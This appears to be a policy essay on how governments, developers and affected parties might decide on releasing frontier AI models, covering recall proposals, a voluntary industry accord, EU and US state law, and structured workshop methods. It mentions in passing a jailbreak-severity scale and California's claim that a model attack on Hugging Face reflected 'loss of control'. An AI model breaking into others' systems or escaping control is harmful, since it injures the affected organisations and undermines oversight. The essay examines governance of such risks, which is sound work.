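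The administration has good reason to keep some of the material secret. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data, and a detailed list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would interest attackers. Neither concern applies to the timetable, the rules for choosing partners or the way to contest a designation, so the administration could publish those and classify the rest. Small developers have one partial remedy under the June order, which lets any developer ask whether its model is covered.

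The order also assumes that someone controls access to a model throughout, but no one does once its weights are public. Open-weight developers therefore have more reason than most to know the threshold in advance, but they are also less likely to have seen the framework.

### What a power to recall would need

Several critics of the June shutdown still want the government to be able to recall a dangerous model. Brad Carson, the head of a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told Gold that it is appropriate to recall dangerous products, including AI models, but that the government must do it openly and fairly. Anthropic takes a similar view. Two days before the order, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

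The most detailed plan comes from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency, built on CAISI, that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute threat from a model already on sale, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary remedy. The remedy would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and the developer could go to court.

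The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what criminals can do | Conditions on use, narrower access, fuller records |
| A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

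Under this scheme, Fable 5's users might have lost about three days to a false alarm instead of 18. Classifying Amazon's finding still wouldn't have been easy, because Anthropic would have put it in the top row and Sacks would have put it at or near the bottom.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started to draft a scale that could help. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily people can discover the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on taking attackers beyond existing tools. But if it really consisted of asking the model to repair some code, it could score high on ease of use. Testers can settle each score separately, but combining the scores requires a value judgement. It would be best to make that judgement before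 the next alarm and to involve people other than developers.

Rasser's proposal also needs money. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It has nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five developers to test models before release. Critics expect companies to capture any such agency, or a president to politicise it. Rasser answers that the June shutdown already resulted from one company's private report to a cabinet member, which is a clear example of capture. His safeguards include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public findings and several competing evaluators. These would reduce the danger, but a president who could appoint all the leaders over time would still have considerable influence.

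Legal authority to stop a model works only if the developer can switch it off. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. A separate bill from Moran would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, published by Lieu's office. A kill switch would work for models like Fable 5 but not for models whose weights have been published.

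### The White House Accord

The administration turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

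The companies agreed to four layers of control. During training and use, they will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

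At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates, according to CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

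The auditors may therefore start a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The wording on board committees is also weaker than the rest, since the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting by that date.

Under the accord, each company still decides whether to release a model. It doesn't have to ask permission, wait for the audit to finish or stop at a given test result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and agree the scope. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord's four layers don't include a report to the public or to a regulator. If a company breaks its promise, the others can complain and the president can criticise it, but a harmed customer can't sue under the accord.

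The accord still has some value. OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its embedded assessments, so staff and directors can cite it too when they ask for an audit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that the measures might eventually become law. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

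### Rules set in advance

The European Union wrote its rules before it had a particular model to deal with. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through appointed experts. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

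The European Commission can stop a release, but a provider that judges the risks acceptable doesn't need its permission to launch a model. The Commission would usually step in after the launch. Its powers also apply only in the EU, so a model it took off the European market could stay on sale in New York.

The Commission's power differs from Lutnick's letter mainly in procedure. A provider knows beforehand which duties apply and what the Commission may do, has a right to be heard before being fined, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. This procedure takes time, which is a disadvantage if an attack is under way. The power is also new, and a provider could contest how serious a risk must be to justify a recall.

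Three American states have chosen lighter rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model at launch, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires audits. None of the three states requires developers to obtain approval before a release, so a company can comply fully and still release a model that the state's experts consider dangerous. The laws do allow the state to hold a company to its published commitments and learn about safety incidents earlier.

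| Measure | Can officials stop a release? | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| June order and review framework | No | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Export control letter | Yes, but on a disputed legal basis | A licence before any foreign national gets access |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee, all voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU and usually after launch | Documentation, and risk assessment and reduction for the most capable models |
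| California's SB 53 | No | Disclosure and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois' law | No | Disclosure and audits |

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. A draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some of these laws, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June. A single national rule would be simpler for developers. But if Congress replaced the states' disclosure rules with only the accord, no American law written for frontier models would require a developer to tell anyone about a dangerous model.

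### California's suit against OpenAI

A state that can't block a model's release can still sue the developer over what happens afterward. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro.

The state sued about four months after the attack, and OpenAI had launched several more models by then. A court can't undo the intrusion, and a judgment could take years. But a lawsuit provides safeguards that the June shutdown lacked. The state has to make its accusations in public and prove them, OpenAI can respond, and an independent judge decides. A trial may also reveal internal records that no assessor has been free to publish.

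Lawsuits can also influence later releases, as the Florida attorney general's request to a court aims to do. A company that expects to defend a launch before a judge has a reason to record why it went ahead. The threat of a lawsuit works best for harms that are large enough to sue over and small enough for the company to pay for. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid for a month, the damage could exceed any amount a court could make the developer pay.

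## Structured discussion among parties who disagree

A government or a court can end a dispute about a release by imposing an answer, but the parties will probably resume the argument when the next model is ready. Researchers in management and planning have developed procedures for groups that have to act while their members still disagree. In these procedures, the group works out what it can decide now, what it has to find out first and what it can leave for later.

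### What problem structuring methods have in common

These procedures, called problem structuring methods, come from operational research, which uses analysis to help organisations make decisions. Operational researchers normally start with an already defined problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery route. Problem structuring methods are for groups whose members define the problem differently, so they suit the contested parts of a release decision better than the technical ones.

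The members work around a diagram or table that everyone can see, and they change it as they talk. *Issues Mapping*, a paper about a dispute over genetic engineering, treats this as the main difference from an ordinary meeting or a focus group. This lets people attack a line on the diagram without attacking the person who drew it. A facilitator keeps the discussion going and stops the most confident speakers from taking over.

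The group looks for a course of action that is good enough on each of several criteria, because its members don't share a single measure of what is best. It also tries to keep options open in case its forecasts are wrong. It doesn't have to reach a consensus, and sometimes it produces only an agreed account of how members differ and what they could all accept.

Franco, a researcher quoted in *Issues Mapping*, thinks problem structuring works best as dialogue, in which people look for what is sound in each other's positions. Franco distinguishes dialogue from persuasion, in which one side tries to change the other's mind, and from debate, in which each side tries to win. A developer that sends its public relations staff to win over the critics is therefore unlikely to get much from problem structuring.

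### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

One of these methods, strategic assumption surfacing and testing, is meant for cases in which people favour different plans because they make conflicting assumptions. It started from the observation that every plan depends on the planner's assumptions, which often go unstated. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Richard Mason (1969) wanted a planning technique to expose those assumptions, so that managers could reconsider them, and to suggest better ones. He developed this idea into the method with Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff.

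Suppose people disagree about whether to release a model with strong hacking skills to the public in March or to keep it with vetted users until September. The method has five phases, which the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* sets out:

1. Form groups of six to eight people. The members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook. Here one group favours March and the other September.
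2. Surface the assumptions. Each group meets separately, lists the people with a stake in the decision and writes down what its plan assumes about them. The March group might assume that a filter will stop most criminals, that hospitals will use the model to repair their systems within 60 days, and that the press will welcome the launch. The September group might assume that no rival will release a similar model before then, and that hospitals will use the six months for repairs.
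3. Debate within each group. The members ask whether it would matter if the opposite of each assumption were true. The March group can drop the one about the press, because hostile articles wouldn't make its plan more dangerous. It then rates the others by importance and certainty. The plan can rest on assumptions that are both important and fairly certain, while those that are important but doubtful may need research.
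4. Debate between the groups. A spokesperson for each group presents its ratings, and at first the others may only ask for clarification. Then everybody debates the combined list. They can reword a disputed assumption until both groups accept it.
5. Bring the results together. Everyone suggests ways to resolve the remaining disputes, and any assumption still in dispute becomes a subject for investigation. When the decision is due, the participants debate the new evidence and judge which set of assumptions to rely on.

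In this example, both plans depend on hospitals making repairs quickly. If most hospitals need 300 days, they will be exposed to attackers whether the launch is in March or September. The two groups might then spend less time arguing about dates and more on how to speed up the repairs, which neither had treated as part of the decision.

The certainty ratings record only what a group believes, and people who want a March launch have a motive to call the filter reliable. Debate between the groups is the main protection against this, but it works only if the other group includes someone who understands filters well enough to challenge the rating. The method is better at exposing doubtful beliefs than at resolving conflicts of values, such as whether anyone should have to wait for the slowest clinics.

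### The strategic choice approach

John Friend and Allen Hickling's strategic choice approach deals with values more directly. It began in the late 1960s, when operational researchers and social scientists from the Tavistock Institute in London studied how people plan together in practice. *STRAD 2 for Windows* (Friend, 2002), the manual for a computer program based on the approach, says that a workshop typically brings together 6 to 15 people for between half a day and two days. They concentrate on the decisions they currently face rather than writing a comprehensive plan.

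The work has four parts. In *shaping*, the group lists its decisions and picks a few that are important, urgent or closely linked. In *designing*, it lists the options for each decision and works out which ones can go together. In *comparing*, it judges the effects of the combinations that remain. In *choosing*, it decides what to do about its uncertainties and how to proceed. The group can switch between these parts at any time, and Hobbs (2023), in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*, stresses that they aren't sequential steps.

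The most distinctive feature is how the group handles uncertainty. Friend observed that people facing a hard decision tend to call for three different responses. Some want more investigation, some want clearer guidance on policy, and others want to look at the decision alongside related ones. He traced these responses to three kinds of uncertainty:

- If people are unsure about the *facts*, the group can commission a test, a survey or a forecast.
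- If they are unsure about the *values* that should guide them, they need a political response, such as consulting the people they represent or reconciling conflicting interests.
- If they are unsure about *other people's decisions*, they can negotiate or plan jointly with those people.

Labelling the uncertainties makes it harder to answer every doubt with another study. A developer's staff might ask for a new benchmark when the difficulty is that nobody has said how much risk to accept. Friend claims that the approach reduces the effort of gathering information more often than it increases it. The third kind of uncertainty also adds to the earlier tests for separating puzzles from contested questions. Under those tests, a rival's launch date is a puzzle, but talking to the rival may be the best way to learn it.

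The workshop ends with a "progress package", a grid that separates decisions from uncertainties, and what the group will deal with now from what it will leave for later. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Choice Approach* calls this grid a "commitment package".

### A release worked through

For example, a developer might be deciding whether to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It could meet a government security official, a hospital network and a consumer group for two days, with an independent facilitator.

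During **shaping**, the participants first list whatever concerns them. One entry, "How skilled are the criminals?", is an uncertainty, and another, "protect small clinics", is a standard for comparing options. The other three are closely linked decisions: who gets access, how strict the safeguards are, and whether the government reviews the model first.

**Designing.** Access can be internal, vetted or public. Safeguards can be strict or standard, and strict ones block more attacks but also more legitimate repair work. The developer can go through the 30-day government review or skip it. These options give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

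The group then rules out combinations that cannot work and records its reasons:

- It rules out public access with standard safeguards, because criminals could use too much of the model's ability. This removes two combinations.
- It rules out public access without a review, because the official's department would try to stop the launch. This removes one more.
- It rules out a review for internal use, because the department reviews only models that are about to leave the company. This removes another two.

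Seven combinations remain. The consumer group accepts the third reason only for now, because unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. The reason is on the wall, so the group can return to it. If the department agreed to review internal models, two combinations would come back, making nine.

**Comparing.** The developer wants revenue and an early launch. The official wants to keep the model away from criminals and to examine it first. The hospitals want a tool that helps them repair their systems soon. The consumer group wants an outside check, but it would also like ordinary people to have access. Each party rates the seven combinations:

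| | Access, safeguards and review | Developer | Security official | Hospitals | Consumer group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internal, strict, no review | Poor | Tolerable | Poor | Tolerable |
| B | Internal, standard, no review | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| C | Vetted, strict, 30-day review | Tolerable | Good | Tolerable | Good |
| D | Vetted, strict, no review | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Poor |
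| E | Vetted, standard, 30-day review | Tolerable | Tolerable | Good | Tolerable |
| F | Vetted, standard, no review | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| G | Public, strict, 30-day review | Good | Poor | Tolerable | Tolerable |

Every party rates C at least as highly as A, B and D, so the group can set those three aside. Of the other four, only C and E have no "poor" rating. Both give vetted users access after a review. The dispute, which began over whether to release the model, has narrowed for now to how strict the safeguards should be for vetted users.

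That result depends on a rule that nobody has to accept an option they rate as poor. The rule gives each party a veto, which is a value choice. The developer could object that a single official shouldn't be able to exclude public access. Adding up the ratings would be no more neutral, since "poor" might mean a disappointing quarter for the developer and a closed ward for a hospital. It is best to agree on the rule before anyone fills in the table, because afterwards everybody can see which rule favours them.

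**Choosing.** The group now lists the uncertainties that could affect the choice between C and E, or the timing:

| Uncertainty | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How much legitimate repair work do the strict safeguards block? | Facts | Test them on 200 of the hospitals' past requests |
| How easily could a thief take over a vetted user's account? | Facts | Hire specialists to try |
| How much blocked repair work is acceptable in return for less misuse? | Values | The hospitals and the consumer group consult their members, then all four parties try to agree on a limit |
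| Will the government ask for changes after its review? | Others' decisions | The official arranges weekly meetings between the reviewers and the developer |
| Will a rival release a similar model within the month? | Others' decisions | Ask the rival, if competition law allows it, and otherwise watch for signs |

The parties have to agree on the limit before the test. Suppose they agree to choose standard safeguards if the strict ones block more than 5 per cent of legitimate requests, as long as the accounts prove secure. If the strict safeguards block 24 of the 200 requests, or 12 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7.5 to 16.5 per cent, so the rate is clearly above the limit. If they block 12 requests, or 6 per cent, the interval runs from about 3 to 9 per cent, which includes the limit. The parties would then need to test more requests or decide which safeguards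 to choose when the result is unclear.

If the parties can't agree on a limit, the test won't help them much. They would have to start with the strict safeguards, because safeguards are easier to relax later than to tighten, or let someone with authority decide.

The group finishes with its progress package:

| | Decisions | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Submit the model for review. Publish the criteria for vetted access and invite applications | Test the safeguards and the accounts by day 20. Consult members about the limit by day 10 |
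| **Future** | Choose strict or standard safeguards on day 30. Consider public access after three months of vetted use | Watch for a rival's launch, and meet again within three days if one happens |

The developer can start the review and the vetting immediately because both C and E require them. The group can study the safeguards during the 30-day review, so the studies add no delay. None of this requires the parties to agree about public access. When they return to that question after three months, they can use vetted users' reports and the earlier calculation of when the benefits of a staged release outweigh its drawbacks.

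The package includes a plan for a rival's launch because such a launch could change the result. If a rival were about to release a similar model, the developer might rate a 30-day wait as poor instead of tolerable. C and E would then fail the test, as the other five already do, and no combination would be acceptable to everyone. The parties would have to change the options, perhaps by asking for a ten-day review, or admit that any choice would be unacceptable to at least one of them.

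### Proposals made for AI

Several people have proposed procedures for AI that involve more parties than the developer, though none closely resembles the workshop above.

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board to help developers coordinate their releases and develop norms for the whole field. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-3, that people can adapt to many tasks. A board that sees several companies' models can build up something like case law, so that later developers know how it treated earlier ones. A company's own reviewers usually see only that company's models.

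Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to data, code and models. Their proposal leaves out deployment to users, which causes most of the disputes in 2026. Norms for research access are probably easier to agree on, because there are fewer recipients and a board can check who they are. A board for commercial launches would also have to handle trade secrets and pressure from investors, and developers could ignore it unless a law or contract required otherwise. In early 2023, AI research had no standards body and no organization that usually convened discussions about release.

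The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took on part of that role. In 2023, it published guidance for foundation model providers and invited public comments until 15 January 2024. The guidance recommends different practices depending on how capable a model is and how the provider plans to release it. In the announcement, Partnership on AI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, called it the first comprehensive guidance for model providers.

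Guidance of this kind lets people argue about a rule before they know which company it will hurt, which makes agreement easier. But the hardest disputes concern details that no general rule settles, such as whether a particular filter is good enough for a particular model. Publishing guidance also doesn't get parties who disagree, such as a hospital and a security official, to meet when a launch is three weeks away.

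The most detailed procedure, from *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), is designed to help policymakers choose a response to an AI system operating in their country, from a law to an information campaign. Fourie thinks regulators concentrate heavily on risk, and wants participants also to consider whether a system expands what people can do and the opportunities they have. Participants start from the United Nations' development goals, such as health, education and decent work.

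The process has three stages:

1. Policymakers first meet representatives of affected people, independent experts and the developer. They agree on the scope, the deadline, who will take part, what counts as evidence and what happens if nobody can reach a consensus. They also appoint facilitators.
2. A wider group then discusses the system itself. For each area, such as health, the participants judge whether the system clearly helps people, clearly constrains them or does some of both. They record the arguments in a log and don't try to calculate a score.
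3. The people from the first stage return to decide. The facilitators check whether everyone followed the rules. Interpreters, who explain technical points and help affected people to express their views, check whether the record represents those views fairly. The policymakers apply the decision rule they agreed on earlier and publish their reasons, together with any disagreements that remain.

Two of these ideas would improve any discussion about a release. If the parties agree in advance on what to do without a consensus, one that benefits from the status quo can't win just by refusing to agree. Interpreters would help a clinic's manager question a claim about jailbreaks without first becoming a specialist. But Fourie intends the result to be read alongside separate risk assessments, so somebody still has to weigh the benefits against the dangers. He also expects the process to take considerable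 but not prohibitive time.

### Asking the public

AI companies have consulted the public about how models should behave, which is an easier question to put to a large group than whether to release a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that a developer uses in training. The participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

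About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's list emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from this research to the constitution for Claude 3.

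The method worked partly because Anthropic could leave out statements that divided the participants. A list of principles is still useful without its most controversial entries, but people deciding on a release have to settle whether to publish the weights even when they disagree about it. The participants also had no say in when or to whom Anthropic would release a model.

Deliberative mapping, a British method, shows where participants disagree. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* describes how a group of citizens and a group of specialists each compare and rank the same options according to their own priorities, and meet at one point to discuss them. Researchers have used it to consider the shortage of donor kidneys and the disposal of radioactive waste in the UK. For a frontier model, both groups could rank internal, vetted and public access. If the citizens changed their ranking after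 hearing how quickly hospitals can make repairs, the disagreement was partly about facts. If both groups accepted the same repair times and still ranked the options differently, the remaining disagreement would probably be about values.

### How well these methods work

Nobody appears to have published a case in which people used a problem structuring method to decide on the release of a frontier model. The evidence comes from other fields, and most of it shows only that the methods are usable, not that they lead to better decisions.

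Mingers and Rosenhead (2004), in *Problem structuring methods in action*, reviewed the use of these methods and classified 51 applications reported in journal articles up to 1998, including the organisation of San Francisco Zoo, hospital outpatient services and livestock management in Nepal. This range is encouraging for anyone who wants to try the methods on a new kind of problem. Kogetsidis (2025), in *Dealing with complexity*, had a further 15 years of published applications to review.

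It is hard to tell from published cases how often the methods succeed, because people are more likely to write up a success. If half of 100 workshops succeed, and researchers publish 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, readers will see 40 successes and 10 failures, which suggests a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. Researchers also disagree about how to judge success. If a workshop ends in a clear understanding of why people disagree, the facilitator might consider it a success, while a developer that needed a decision might consider the two days wasted.

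The approach has had some use in public disputes. Hobbs mentions an early application to local planning in Teesside, in the north of England, where a planner came to value decisions that could be changed later because the future was uncertain. In *Controversy on the streets*, Rosenhead (2004) describes workshops he ran for people who disagreed about the route of a carnival. Like a model release, both cases involved several parties and a deadline, but a release may be harder to undo than a carnival route, which a council can change back the following year.

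The closest published parallel is from New Zealand, where scientists and campaigners had fought over genetic engineering for years. In 2003 and 2004, Karen Cronin and a colleague, Jackson, brought together people with strongly opposed views as part of a government programme. They used a new method in which participants discuss visual maps of the issues. *Issues Mapping* reports that it weakened stereotypes of both scientists and activists, reduced conflict and began to build trust. The participants also found policy options they could all accept. This was a hard case because a genetically engineered organism, like open weights, may be impossible to recall after its release.

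The results come from evaluations by the participants and the researchers during the method's first use, without a comparison group. People who agree to attend such a workshop are probably more open to compromise than those who stay away, and most of the country does not take part. *Issues Mapping* lists how dialogue affects what organisations then do as a priority for further research, and this would matter most to a hospital waiting for a developer's decision. The paper found only a few other uses of problem structuring methods in disputes about science and technology.

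A developer could add to this evidence with little effort by asking workshop participants to write down privately their preferred option, their reasons and what they think the other parties want. They would do this before the workshop, after it and again six months later. If people described their opponents' views more accurately over time and the developer had carried out most of the progress package, the workshop was probably useful, even if nobody had changed their preferred option.

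### Speed, secrecy and power

A developer knows months in advance that it will have to make a decision, since training takes weeks or months and testing follows. Developers will still object that they have no time, because a launch can move by weeks when a rival announces a model, and finding participants takes longer than the workshop itself. To save time, a developer could keep a standing group that already knows the method and call it together when the first test results arrive. The dispute over Fable 5 began as an emergency but lasted 18 days, which was long enough for a two-day meeting. If an attack is already under way, someone has to act first and hold the discussion afterwards.

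Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the participants need to know what the model can do, but a detailed account could help attackers or competitors, and some government tests are classified. Often a summary is enough. The hospitals in the example need to know that the model can take over a network like theirs and how long repairs will take, but they don't need to see the method of attack. A few participants could examine the confidential evidence and tell the others whether the summary is fair, though this works only if the others had a say in choosing them. Competition law may also prevent rival companies from discussing launch dates.

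The parties also have very unequal power. The developer holds the weights, knows the most about the model and can pay people to prepare its case. A government can threaten the developer, as OpenAI had reason to fear in June 2026. *Issues Mapping* accepts that problem structuring does little to improve mutual understanding when one side coerces the other or only pretends to listen. Power can also affect which questions seem reasonable. Officials and companies often assume that experts contribute facts while the public contributes values, so nobody examines the experts' values. In a release decision, the developer's engineers might present a safeguard's pass mark as a technical matter and leave the consumer group to talk about its members' fears.

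A facilitator can't remove these differences but can limit their effect. Someone other than the developer could pay the facilitator and cover the costs of taking part for clinics and consumer groups. The participants could spend the first hour on what the discussion leaves out, such as whether the company should have trained the model at all. If the developer refuses to discuss that, the others at least know the discussion's limits and can decide whether to stay.

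Whoever selects the participants can influence the result. If the developer in the worked example had invited only the hospitals, the developer and the hospitals would probably have chosen option F (vetted access with standard safeguards and no review), because it is the only option that both rate as good. Fourie proposes that affected people volunteer through an open invitation, and that no expert should work for the developer. An open invitation prevents the developer from choosing friendly critics, but it favours people who have spare time and already follow AI. Drawing some places by lot would help, as would publishing a list of missing groups, such as hospitals abroad.

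A workshop can also include only so many people. *Problem structuring methods for large group interventions* (2004) notes that facilitators have usually worked with fewer than 20, though it draws on experience with more than 25 larger groups and discusses meetings of up to 1,000. Organizers could instead hold many small workshops, but whoever combined the results would have considerable influence.

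The most serious objection is that a developer can take part and then do what it had already planned. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) finds that people affected by AI systems have little or no say in how companies develop them. It points to other fields where the law gives affected people real power. Under an Indian law of 2013, for example, the government needs the consent of 80 per cent of affected families before it can acquire land for a private company.

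That rule is hard to copy for a frontier model because nobody can list the people it might harm, the way an official can list the families who live on a piece of land. A binding vote by the 15 people in a workshop would also give them power over millions of others who never chose them. It makes more sense to bind the developer to the procedure than to the result. Before the workshop, the developer could promise in writing either to carry out the progress package or to publish, before the launch, its reasons for departing from it. If a law required large developers to keep such promises, a hospital could sue over a broken one without proving that the release itself was wrong.
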